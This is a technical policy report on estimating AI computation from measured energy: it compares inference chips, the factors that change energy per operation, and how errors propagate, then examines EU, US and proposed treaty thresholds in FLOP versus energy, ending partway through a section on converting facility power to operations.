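Tschand and colleagues found that efficiency on the four older MLPerf Tiny tasks rose by 79 to more than 1,000 times over the benchmark's early rounds, then levelled off. New accelerators probably account for much of the gain, but lower voltages and better software may too, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

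### Groq, Cerebras and Taalas

The largest claimed savings involve chips that keep a language model entirely on the chip. Ganti and Xu, who work for the chip-design company XgenSilicon, compare several of them on Llama 3.1 8B. They take the speed that one user sees and divide it by a power figure. Inverting their results gives joules per token:

| Platform | Tokens per second | Watts | Origin of the watts | Joules per token |
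|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | 700 | chip's rating | 3.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | 1,000 | chip's rating | 2.8 |
| Groq | 594 | 300 | estimate | 0.51 |
| SambaNova | 932 | 300 | estimate | 0.32 |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | 15,000 | estimate | 7.6 |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | 250 | company's website | 0.015 |
| Ganti and Xu's design | 29,809 | 51 | projection | 0.0017 |

Ganti and Xu did not measure any of these power figures. Taalas's figure may come from a measurement, but they cite only the company's statement of its server power.

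The GPUs rank poorly mainly because the calculation assigns a whole GPU's power to one user. In *AI Application Benchmarking*, an H200 running Llama 3 8B with a large batch produced 2,418 tokens per second with a power limit of 700 watts, which is at most 0.29 joules per token. That is a tenth of the table's figure for the same chip, and lower than the figures for Groq and SambaNova. Those companies' systems can also serve several users at once, so a fair ranking would need the total output of every system.

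Groq's rank depends almost entirely on the assumed 300 watts. Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 35 Groq chips, even at one byte per weight, so 300 watts would leave less than 9 watts for each chip. If 300 watts were the power of a single card, 35 cards would draw 10,500 watts and, at the same speed, use 18 joules per token for one user. Groq would then fall from fourth to last, below Cerebras.

Patel and Singh give another figure for Groq, 1 to 3 joules per token for a model with 70 billion weights, but do not describe it as a measurement. If the system served one user at the 300 tokens per second they list, its 576 chips would draw 300 to 900 watts in total, or less than 2 watts each. If the figure is right, it must therefore spread the system's power over many users. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token on a busy B200 GPU with a model slightly less than half as large. Groq's system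 probably uses several times more energy per token than a busy GPU, and its advantage is speed for each user.

The opposite choice puts Cerebras at a disadvantage, since the table attributes the power of an entire 15-kilowatt system to a single user. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 of the wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory. The remaining 28 could hold the stored context of about 200 requests with 1,024 tokens each. If the system served 20 users, each at the listed speed, its energy per token would fall from 7.6 joules to 0.38. Total output and power would have to be measured together to show whether it can.

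Taalas's figure is extraordinary but physically plausible. At 16 billion operations per token, the whole server would use 0.92 picojoules per operation. The A100 uses about 0.70 picojoules per operation for 16-bit arithmetic alone, so a newer chip that uses narrower numbers and fetches almost no data could perhaps reach 0.92 in total. Based on the table, an H200 uses about 200 times as much energy as the HC1, or 20 times as much when the H200 runs a large batch. An independent power measurement would be especially useful because even a 20-fold advantage would far exceed those measured for the Qualcomm and Apple chips.

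### Chips that exist only as designs

Nobody has made the chip in the last row of the table. Ganti and Xu's compiler generated the design and estimated its speed and power, and they say competitive claims need testing in silicon first. Their figure of 29,809 tokens per second also assumes a batch of three, but the table lists it as the speed for one user.

Ganti and Xu's projected power of 51 watts conflicts with their own figure of 0.5 picojoules per bit for reading ROM. The model's weights contain about 120 billion bits, so reading them once takes 0.06 joules. At 29,809 tokens per second, reading the weights for every token would draw about 1,800 watts. Two things reduce this. The three requests can share each read, and the design uses speculative decoding, in which a small predictor guesses several tokens and the full model checks them together. Ganti and Xu credit speculative decoding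 with a factor of about 1.6. Even with both reductions, reading the weights would draw about 380 watts, so the projected 580 tokens per joule is not a credible estimate of what such a chip would achieve.

A working prototype is a better basis for an estimate, though the result is still a projection. Ando, Eto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration*, ran Qwen3 models on an FPGA version of their accelerator, then calculated how it would perform as a 28-nanometre ASIC. They project that the ASIC would be slower than Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, but would use up to 44.4 times less energy. It would use up to 13.6 times less energy than a low-power Nvidia board. The paper reports energy as "power-delay product", which is power multiplied by time.

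In Ando and colleagues' prototype, moving data between the host and the accelerator took up most of the time during text generation, a delay that a simulation of the arithmetic would not have shown. Their design is not specific to AI, and they kept it programmable because they expect chips tied to particular algorithms or number formats to become obsolete quickly.

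## Can measured energy be converted into an amount of computation?

An auditor who knows the chip, the model and the settings can convert measured energy into a number of operations to within perhaps 15%. An auditor who knows only the energy could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The conversion is a single division:

**operations = (measured energy − overhead energy) / energy per operation**

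Overhead energy is the energy the machine used for anything other than the operations in question, such as idle power. In *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs*, Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues (2020) used the same relation in reverse to find the energy of one GPU instruction. They ran a short program that repeated the instruction five million times, then ran it again without those instructions. They divided the difference in energy by the number of instructions to get the energy of each.

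This worked because they had written the program, so they knew the count and could run everything except the instructions they wanted to measure. Someone with only a meter reading has to get the overhead and the energy per operation from elsewhere.

The energy per operation and the overhead must also be defined consistently. If energy per operation covers only arithmetic, the overhead must include memory reads, idle power and all other energy use. If it is total energy divided by the number of operations, it already includes the overhead, so the separate overhead term is zero. Either definition is valid, but dividing total energy by the arithmetic-only figure gives far too many operations.

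### Which operations?

The number of operations a model requires follows from its design. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) counts two operations per weight for each token, plus an amount for relating tokens to each other that grows with the length of the text.

The number of operations the hardware executes can be quite different. Karfakis and colleagues found that padding can multiply it by up to 64 on a GPU's matrix units, and speculative decoding adds work on guesses that the model then rejects. Executing more operations can even save energy. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a method that replaces each 32-bit multiplication with nine 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's GB200, this was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices, so the chip executed nine times as many multiplications with roughly 30% less energy.

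Inconsistent definitions of "operation" also cause mistakes. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) uses three definitions, and an earlier draft mixed them up by counting some multiply-and-add steps as one operation while dividing by chip ratings that count them as two. An auditor who did the same would be wrong by a factor of two, before any error in measuring energy.

Neither count measures useful output. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) compared small models on two programming tasks. Operation counts did not correlate with inference energy when the models looked for duplicated code, but correlated positively with it when they looked for security flaws. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the number of weights is an even weaker predictor of energy.

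Tokens aren't a fixed unit of work either, because each new token increases the work needed for later ones. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for this from the structure of language models. By this formula, an agent's request uses 13 times the energy of an ordinary one, mostly because the agent's prompts are long. Reusing stored results for the repeated parts of the prompt cuts the ratio only to 4.8, because the model still has to read the stored context for every token it writes.

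### What changes the energy per operation?

Narrower number formats need smaller circuits, which use less energy per operation. In *FPnew* (2020), a design for an arithmetic unit, one multiply-and-add takes 26.7 picojoules with 64-bit numbers and 65% less with 32-bit numbers, and the energy roughly halves at each further step down to 8 bits. *FPGAs and Picojoules* (Borras, Barley and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for 7-nanometre chips that follow a similar pattern, with 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication, 0.34 for a 16-bit one and 0.07 for an 8-bit integer one. But dividing the A100's rated power by its rated 8-bit speed gives 0.64 picojoules per operation, nine times the figure for an 8-bit multiplication. Most of the chip's power goes to things other than multiplying, so a narrower format saves much less on a whole chip than in its arithmetic units.

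**Voltage and clock speed.** In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured matrix multiplication on the B200, which lowers its clock speed to stay within a 1,000-watt limit. Voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the top, so the last increases in speed require the most extra power. An older power model that assumes voltage rises linearly with clock speed was wrong by 7% on the B200 and 36% on a version of the H100.

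**Input values.** In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100. The chip drew 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were the same and 398 watts when they were random. It also ran 4% slower with random entries, so energy per operation rose 74%, from 12.3 to 21.4 picojoules.

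In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse changed power by up to 38% by changing only the input values, with no change in speed. The largest effects came from unusual data, such as sorted matrices or numbers with nearly identical bits, while the spread of ordinary random values made no significant difference. Power probably varies less in real models than in these extreme cases. However, Gregersen and colleagues suggest reordering a model's weights to save power, which would lower the energy per operation without changing the calculation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this evidence and cautions that a change in power doesn't always bring a change in speed.

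Liu and colleagues attribute 17.9% of the B200's energy during a large matrix multiplication to moving data, even though the operation reuses data heavily. Their program did the same multiplication with less data movement and used 5.5% less energy. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) found that moving less data also let an H100 run up to 3% faster, because the saved power allowed a higher clock speed.

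**Utilisation.** Batching raises utilisation and lets requests share each read of the model's weights. In the earlier example of an A100 running a model with 8 billion weights, going from a single request to a batch of 64 cuts the total energy per operation from 38 picojoules to 2.5.

**Chip generation.** The energy needed for arithmetic has fallen faster than the energy needed to read memory. In figures that Borras and colleagues collected, the energy of a 16-bit multiplication fell from 1.1 picojoules at 45 nanometres to 0.34 picojoules at 7 nanometres, while the energy of reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory fell only from 10 to 7.5 picojoules. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that the B200 was 32% more energy-efficient than the older H200. A newer chip can also be less efficient. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell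 Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), the RTX 5080, a gaming card, did less work per watt than an older Hopper GPU in most 8-bit tests, possibly because its software was immature.

The table compares the size of these effects. Where a study reports energy per token for one model, the ratio between two measurements is the same for energy per required operation.

| What changes | Comparison | Energy per operation |
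|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit instead of 16-bit language models (Chung and colleagues) | 29% less to 56% more |
| Voltage and clock speed | lower clock speed on an H200 (Ma and colleagues) | 20 to 32% less |
| Input values | random instead of identical values on an A100 (Bhalachandra and colleagues) | 74% more |
| Memory traffic | less data movement on a B200 (Liu and colleagues) | 5.5% less |
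| Memory traffic and utilisation | batch of 64 instead of 1 on an H100 (*Inference for Reasoning Models*) | 43 to 47 times less |
| Idle time | replayed traffic instead of constant work (Lei and colleagues) | 1.08 to 2.9 times as much |
| Chip generation | B200 instead of H100 (Chung and colleagues) | 82% less to 53% more, median 35% less |

### What does one kilowatt-hour represent?

Qwen 3 32B has about 33 billion weights, so it requires roughly 66 billion operations per token, or two per weight, excluding attention, the step that relates tokens to each other. Dividing the GPU energy per token that Chung and colleagues measured on a B200 by this number gives the energy per operation.

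| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Joules per token | Picojoules per FLOP | FLOP per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, batches of up to 512 | 0.151 | 2.3 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chat, batches of 128 | 0.209 | 3.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Problem solving, batches of 128 | 0.312 | 4.7 | 0.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chip's 16-bit rating | | 0.44 | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The same model on the same chip therefore does half as much computation per kilowatt-hour when it solves problems as when it chats. An auditor who measured the energy perfectly but didn't know which task the model was running could misestimate the computation by a factor of two.

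The last row is the B200's rated power of 1,000 watts divided by its rated speed. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) uses this calculation as an ideal baseline. Qwen used 5 times as much energy per operation as this baseline in chat and 11 times as much in problem solving. The baseline isn't a strict minimum, because in the test with identical input values the A100 used 40% less energy per operation than its rating implies.

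A common correction divides the rated figure by utilisation, which *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* puts at 0.3 to 0.6 for inference. This raises the figure to between 0.7 and 1.5 picojoules, still well below both measurements. Utilisation is often below 0.3 while a language model is decoding, and no single correction can suit both chat and problem solving.

The count of 66 billion operations per token is approximate because it omits attention over the context. Qwen 3 32B has 64 attention heads in each of its 64 layers, so attention adds about 2.1 million operations for every token of context. Halfway through a 7,035-token answer, this adds 7 billion operations per token, or 11%. Including these operations lowers the problem-solving figure from 4.7 to about 4.3 picojoules per operation but changes the chat figure by about 1%.

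Leaving the prompt out of the operation count has the opposite effect on the gap. The measured energy includes processing the prompts that arrive while the server is busy, but the count covers only the tokens the server generates. Each 100 prompt tokens would add 16% to the operations counted for a 627-token chat answer and 1.4% to those for a 7,035-token answer.

### Why not subtract the overhead?

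Subtracting the energy used for everything except arithmetic should make the energy per operation steadier, since reading weights and waiting for data cause most of the variation. But little of the total remains after the subtraction. Vartziotis and colleagues use 0.52 picojoules per operation for arithmetic on the H100. If the B200 needs about the same, the arithmetic for one Qwen token takes 0.034 joules, which is 23% of the energy per token in chat and 11% in problem solving.

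The overhead is then 0.117 joules per token in chat, and no sensor measures it separately. If an auditor underestimates it by 10%, 0.012 joules of overhead are counted as arithmetic, and the estimated number of operations is 34% too high. In problem solving, the same 10% error makes the estimate 81% too high. An auditor who didn't subtract the overhead would get 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, 4 to 9 times too many.

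Total energy divided by operations is usually the safer figure for inference, if it was measured on the same kind of work. Subtraction makes more sense for large matrix multiplications, where arithmetic takes most of the energy. Subtracting a machine's idle power also works, since an operator can measure it directly.

### How do the uncertainties combine?

When an estimate depends on two uncertain quantities multiplied or divided together, their percentage uncertainties combine approximately as follows:

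**combined uncertainty = √(a² + b² + 2 × r × a × b)**

Here *a* and *b* are the two uncertainties, and *r* is the correlation between the errors they cause in the result. If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and they sometimes partly cancel. If they share a cause that pushes the result in one direction, *r* is 1 and the uncertainties add.

Suppose an auditor knows the model and has an H100's energy reading, but has never tested that model. The sensor may be off by 5%, and repeated runs vary by 4.3%. The formula from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues predicted the energy of 13 models on H100s with an average error of 12%, without being fitted to each model separately. If the three errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 4.3² + 12²), or about 14%. If they are all in the same direction, it is about 21%. These figures are approximate because the 12% is an average error and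 the 5% is closer to a maximum.

When uncertainties are large, it is better to express them as factors and combine their logarithms. For example, an auditor might not know a server's traffic or GPU generation. Batch size might change the energy per operation by a factor of 3, idle time by a factor of 2 and chip generation by a factor of 1.5, all within the measured ranges. If the three are independent, the combined factor is 3.9.

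But batch size and idle time aren't independent. Light traffic makes batches smaller and leaves the GPU idle for longer, so those two factors multiply to 6. Combining that with the independent factor of 1.5 for chip generation gives 6.3. Treating batch size and idle time as independent would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

As with sensor errors, adding more machines makes the estimate more accurate only if the errors are independent. If the auditor uses an energy per operation that is 20% too low for every GPU, the estimated number of operations is 25% too high, however many GPUs the site has.

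### When is the conversion good enough to use?

The conversion works best when the operator can run the declared model on the same machine, at the same load, and measure joules per token. The auditor then divides the total energy by that figure to get the number of tokens, and multiplies by the operations each token requires. The sensor's calibration error cancels, so the remaining error comes mostly from variation between runs and any difference between the test and the real traffic.

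A fixed energy per operation can also work for large matrix multiplications, which dominate training and the reading of prompts. Liu and colleagues tested this on a B200 running near its power limit. They assumed that every FLOP used the same energy and predicted the energy of each program with an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%. An auditor working backwards from energy could therefore overestimate the number of operations by up to a third.

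Their full model cut the average error to 0.7%, but it needs counts of data transfers and other events from inside the GPU. Someone with that much access could probably count the operations directly. The model must also be recalibrated for each kind of input data and each card, even cards with the same model number. Kuruppu and colleagues describe one reason such cards differ. Nvidia makes the H100's chip with 144 processing blocks and sells it with 132 switched on, and which 12 are off varies from chip to chip.

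The conversion is much less reliable when the workload is unknown. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the B200 used about 0.35 picojoules per operation for a large 8-bit matrix multiplication, so a kilowatt-hour corresponds to about 10¹⁹ operations. When the same model of chip runs Qwen 3 32B to solve problems, a kilowatt-hour corresponds to about a thirteenth as many.

Mixed hardware widens the range further. The tests of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier imply about 1.7 picojoules per operation for Qualcomm's chips and 3.7 for an A100, if the reported speeds are right. The U55C, an FPGA serving one request at a time, used 114 picojoules per operation. One kilowatt-hour would therefore represent nearly 70 times as many operations on the Qualcomm chips as on the FPGA, mostly because the FPGA wasn't batching requests.

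For FPGAs, an auditor may have no energy-per-operation figure to start from. Borras and colleagues calculated this figure for the A100 from its published ratings, but had to leave every entry in the same table blank for a recent AMD chip with reconfigurable logic.

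## Which rules count computation, and which count energy?

EU and US lawmakers identify powerful AI models by the computation used to train them rather than the energy. European law calls for energy figures to be documented or reported, but sets no limit on them. An auditor who has only an energy reading must therefore convert it into operations before comparing it with a legal threshold for models.

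| Rule | Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | training | guidance in use |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | training | in force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | training | revoked |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | facilities | revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | training | in force |
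| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | training | signed December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | energy use, no threshold | models | in force |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts | facilities | in force |

None of the thresholds for models counts the inference a company runs for its customers. Qwen 3 32B needs about 66 billion operations per token, so 10²⁵ operations is enough for 240 billion chat answers of 627 tokens. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would reach that total in eight months without changing its model's legal status.

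### The EU threshold

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it but did not change the threshold.

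According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than expected for the amount of computation used. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these requirements.

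The 10²³ figure is a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it applies to models that generate language or that generate images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

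### How a developer counts its operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two formulas. One starts from the hardware:

**training computation = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

The other starts from the model, and works for most large language models that use all their weights for every token:

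**training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion weights took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If utilisation had been 40%, the estimate would be a fifth lower.

The European Commission (2025) accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The wording also does not exclude estimates based on metered energy. Liu and colleagues found an average error of 5.9% for large matrix multiplications, so a developer that metered its own training run could probably stay within 30% most of the time.

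However, the legal count leaves out some operations that use electricity. The Commission excludes evaluations, safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. It also excludes recomputation, in which chips save memory by repeating part of the calculation instead of storing the result. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per weight to the usual six, so the run performs a third more operations than the developer has to declare.

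Some inference does count. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must include the computation for all 100. This makes it harder to estimate computation from energy, because generating text can use several times as much energy per operation as training does.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A 4-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one, though it uses far less energy.

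### The US figures

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also had a threshold for facilities, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes as covering clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second would take roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

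California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU's threshold but below both states'. California's count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

Ansari points out that the EU and US rules and the UK's voluntary system all rely on developers' self-reported figures. None of the three has an independent technical way to check those figures.

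### What European law requires on energy

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the file's contents, including the computation used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Developers of some free, open-source models are exempt from keeping the file unless the model has systemic risk.

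The phrase "of the model" does not make clear whether the figure should include inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarises the duty as covering both training and operations. The developer of an open model would find it hard to supply a total for operations, since it can't meter the machines of everyone who downloads the model.

The Commission is still working out how developers should measure energy use. It ran a consultation in April and May 2026 to support a measurement framework. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study behind the consultation covers training and inference and may lead to an energy and emissions label. Until there is a common method, two developers could report figures with different system boundaries and both comply.

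The rule for facilities is separate and not specific to AI. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their energy use if their computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. In 2026 the Commission proposed a sustainability rating label for data centres. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the label would rely on data that operators already report.

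A data centre's computing equipment would use 4.4 gigawatt-hours in a year if it ran constantly at 500 kilowatts. At 1 to 3 picojoules per FLOP, that is enough energy for 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre just large enough to have to report could therefore take between eight months and two years to train a model that reaches the AI Act's threshold.

### Why an estimated energy figure can't check the computation

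Annex XI lets a developer who doesn't know a model's energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources used. This is reasonable for environmental reporting, especially for developers who rent their chips and have no meter readings. But an energy figure estimated this way can't serve as an independent check on the computation.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declares 8 × 10²⁴. An H100 at its rated 700 watts and 50% utilisation uses 1.4 picojoules per FLOP, so the developer multiplies the declared computation by 1.4 picojoules and reports 3.1 gigawatt-hours. An auditor who divides the reported energy by the same 1.4 picojoules gets 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result would match the declaration whatever number the developer chose. A meter on the chips would have shown about 6.2 gigawatt-hours.

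The check is slightly better when the two figures come from different records. If the developer calculates computation from the number of weights and tokens, and energy from GPU-hours, an honest mistake in one would probably make them inconsistent. But a developer who wanted to hide part of a training run could leave the same part out of both.

The Act also lets the Commission infer training computation partly from energy use. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) let it judge training computation from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, time and energy consumption of training. If the energy estimate was itself calculated from the computation the developer declared, it could not independently confirm that declaration.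 The Commission would need to ask whether the energy figure came from a meter, and which equipment that meter covered.

### Limits in proposed international agreements

Several groups have proposed treaties that would go beyond disclosure and prohibit training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. The four that specify thresholds come from Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The table adds the energy equivalent of each outright limit at 1 to 3 picojoules per FLOP.

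| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Energy at that limit | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.28 to 0.83 GWh | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 to 8.3 GWh | none stated |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 280 to 830 GWh | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 280 to 830 GWh | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strictest limit is very low by current standards. The Commission's example model with only 1 billion weights used about two-thirds of it. All eight small models in the Commission's guidelines would exceed the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Their proposal sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

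Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute, Miotti and colleagues to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre to 10²⁰. If these limits apply to peak rates, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10 and 100 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the rate limit would stop a developer long before the limit on total computation did. At Aguirre's limit, a cluster would get there in about four months.

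A limit on how much computing power someone owns is easier to check than a limit on how they use it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector enforcing a cap on ownership only has to establish that there are no undeclared clusters, not what the declared chips were doing.

### How much electricity is 10²⁵ FLOP?

At 1 picojoule each, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10¹³ joules, or 2.8 gigawatt-hours. At 3 picojoules it takes 8.3. Real training runs could fall outside this range, but the hardware in the Commission's example fits it well:

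| Hardware and boundary | Picojoules per FLOP | Energy for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chips, large 8-bit matrix multiplications | 0.35 | 1.0 GWh |
| H100 chips at rated power, 50% utilisation | 1.4 | 3.9 GWh |
| The same H100s with servers, cooling and power delivery | 3.0 | 8.4 GWh |

The B200 figure comes from tests by Liu and colleagues. It is close to a best case because a real training run also spends time on communication and other work. The last row uses Epoch AI's rating of 1,500 watts per H100.

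A legislator who wanted an energy threshold equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP would have to choose one of these numbers. If the threshold were 8.4 gigawatt-hours at the building's meter, a developer with H100s could train a model with up to 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with B200s could use up to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if each operation took twice the best-case energy and the building used twice as much energy as the chips.

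### The drift of a fixed energy threshold

Even a well-chosen energy threshold would loosen over time, because newer chips do more computation with each joule. The median saving of 35% that Chung and colleagues measured for the B200 over the H100 means that the same energy did 1.54 times as much work. The two chips came out about two years apart, which makes the improvement about 24% a year. If it continued, a limit of 2.8 gigawatt-hours that started out equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP would change as follows:

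| Years after the limit is set | Computation allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The allowance doubles about every three years, but this rate is extrapolated from one pair of chips, and from inference rather than training. The 32% gain that Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran report over the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, suggests a slower rate. Spread over two years, that gain is 15% a year, which would double the allowance in five years. A switch to narrower number formats would make the allowance grow faster, because Chung and colleagues' median compares the chips on the same models and formats and so leaves out that gain.

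A regulator could correct for this by lowering the limit every year. But the right correction differs between developers, because they replace their chips at different times. A limit adjusted for each developer's chips would effectively be a FLOP threshold.

The drift is slow compared with the growth of the largest training runs. According to Ansari, their computation has doubled about every six months, or 16-fold in two years. With a 1.54-fold improvement in efficiency, their energy use would still grow about tenfold. The leading developers would therefore reach a fixed energy limit almost as surely as a fixed FLOP limit, and the drift would mostly benefit developers just behind them.

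### Arguments over the unit

The best argument for an energy threshold is that utilities already meter data centres for billing, while only the developer's own records show the FLOP total. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas precise readings for individual chips could require thousands of devices inside the servers. However, a reading for the whole data centre includes cooling and other equipment, and subtracting their share adds error.

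Large energy use is also hard to hide, but a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't use enough energy for this to help much. Spread over 90 days, it would draw an average of 1.3 to 3.9 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find AI data centres only above about 10 megawatts. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period would draw 130 to 390 megawatts, which a utility would almost certainly notice. Energy use would therefore help reveal runs at the highest of the proposed treaty limits.

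Governments have a reason to collect energy data whether or not they want to regulate powerful models, because it also serves environmental aims and, unlike a FLOP total, helps with planning power grids.

An energy limit favours whoever has the most efficient chips. Environmental rules are meant to do this, but in a treaty meant to limit dangerous capabilities, it would allow more computation to countries with access to the newest hardware. A country cut off from such chips by export controls would have little reason to sign. A limit measured at the building's meter would also favour sites with efficient cooling, which has nothing to do with AI capability.

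Electricity is also less specific to AI than chips are. Baker and colleagues rate high-end AI chips as relatively specialised, and electricity as somewhat specialised in some cases, such as when a data centre has its own substation or power plant. Otherwise the same supply can serve many purposes, and an electricity threshold low enough to cover a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would also cover many facilities that do no AI training.

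Energy tracks capability only loosely, as critics of energy thresholds often point out, and so does FLOP. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the FLOP threshold for this reason when necessary. Better algorithms weaken an energy threshold in the same way, and more efficient chips weaken it further. If better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, a fixed FLOP threshold would allow the equivalent of 16 times as much computation after four years, and a fixed energy threshold about 38 times as much.

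Several other objections apply to both units. Ansari lists ways to get around a threshold, including using a larger model to teach a smaller one, fine-tuning an existing model, and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. Each would lower the reported energy as well as the reported FLOP. A rule that covers only training also leaves out inference, whichever unit it uses, even though a model can improve its answers by using more computation on each one.

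FLOP is a better measure than energy when developers change number formats. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can often get a similar model from the same number of operations, and the Commission counts operations in both formats equally, so both runs have the same total. The 8-bit run would use less energy, so the developer could do more training before reaching an energy threshold.

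FLOP therefore seems the better unit for deciding which models need oversight, and metered energy is more useful for checking whether the declared FLOP is true. European law already requires both figures in the same file. To check FLOP against energy, the Commission would have to require measured energy for large training runs, along with the chip type, the run dates and the equipment the meter covered.

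## How well can an outsider estimate computation from power?

An outsider rarely knows the chips' type, their metered power use and the dates of a run all at once. A forecaster may know only how much power a data centre can draw, and an estimate of computation based on that alone could easily be off by a factor of four or five in either direction. An inspector who can install meters and see the operator's records should do much better, probably more because of the records than the meters.

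### From megawatts to operations

Forecasters convert power to computation with a chain of four inputs:

**operations per second = facility power / PUE × share reaching AI chips × peak operations per joule × utilisation**

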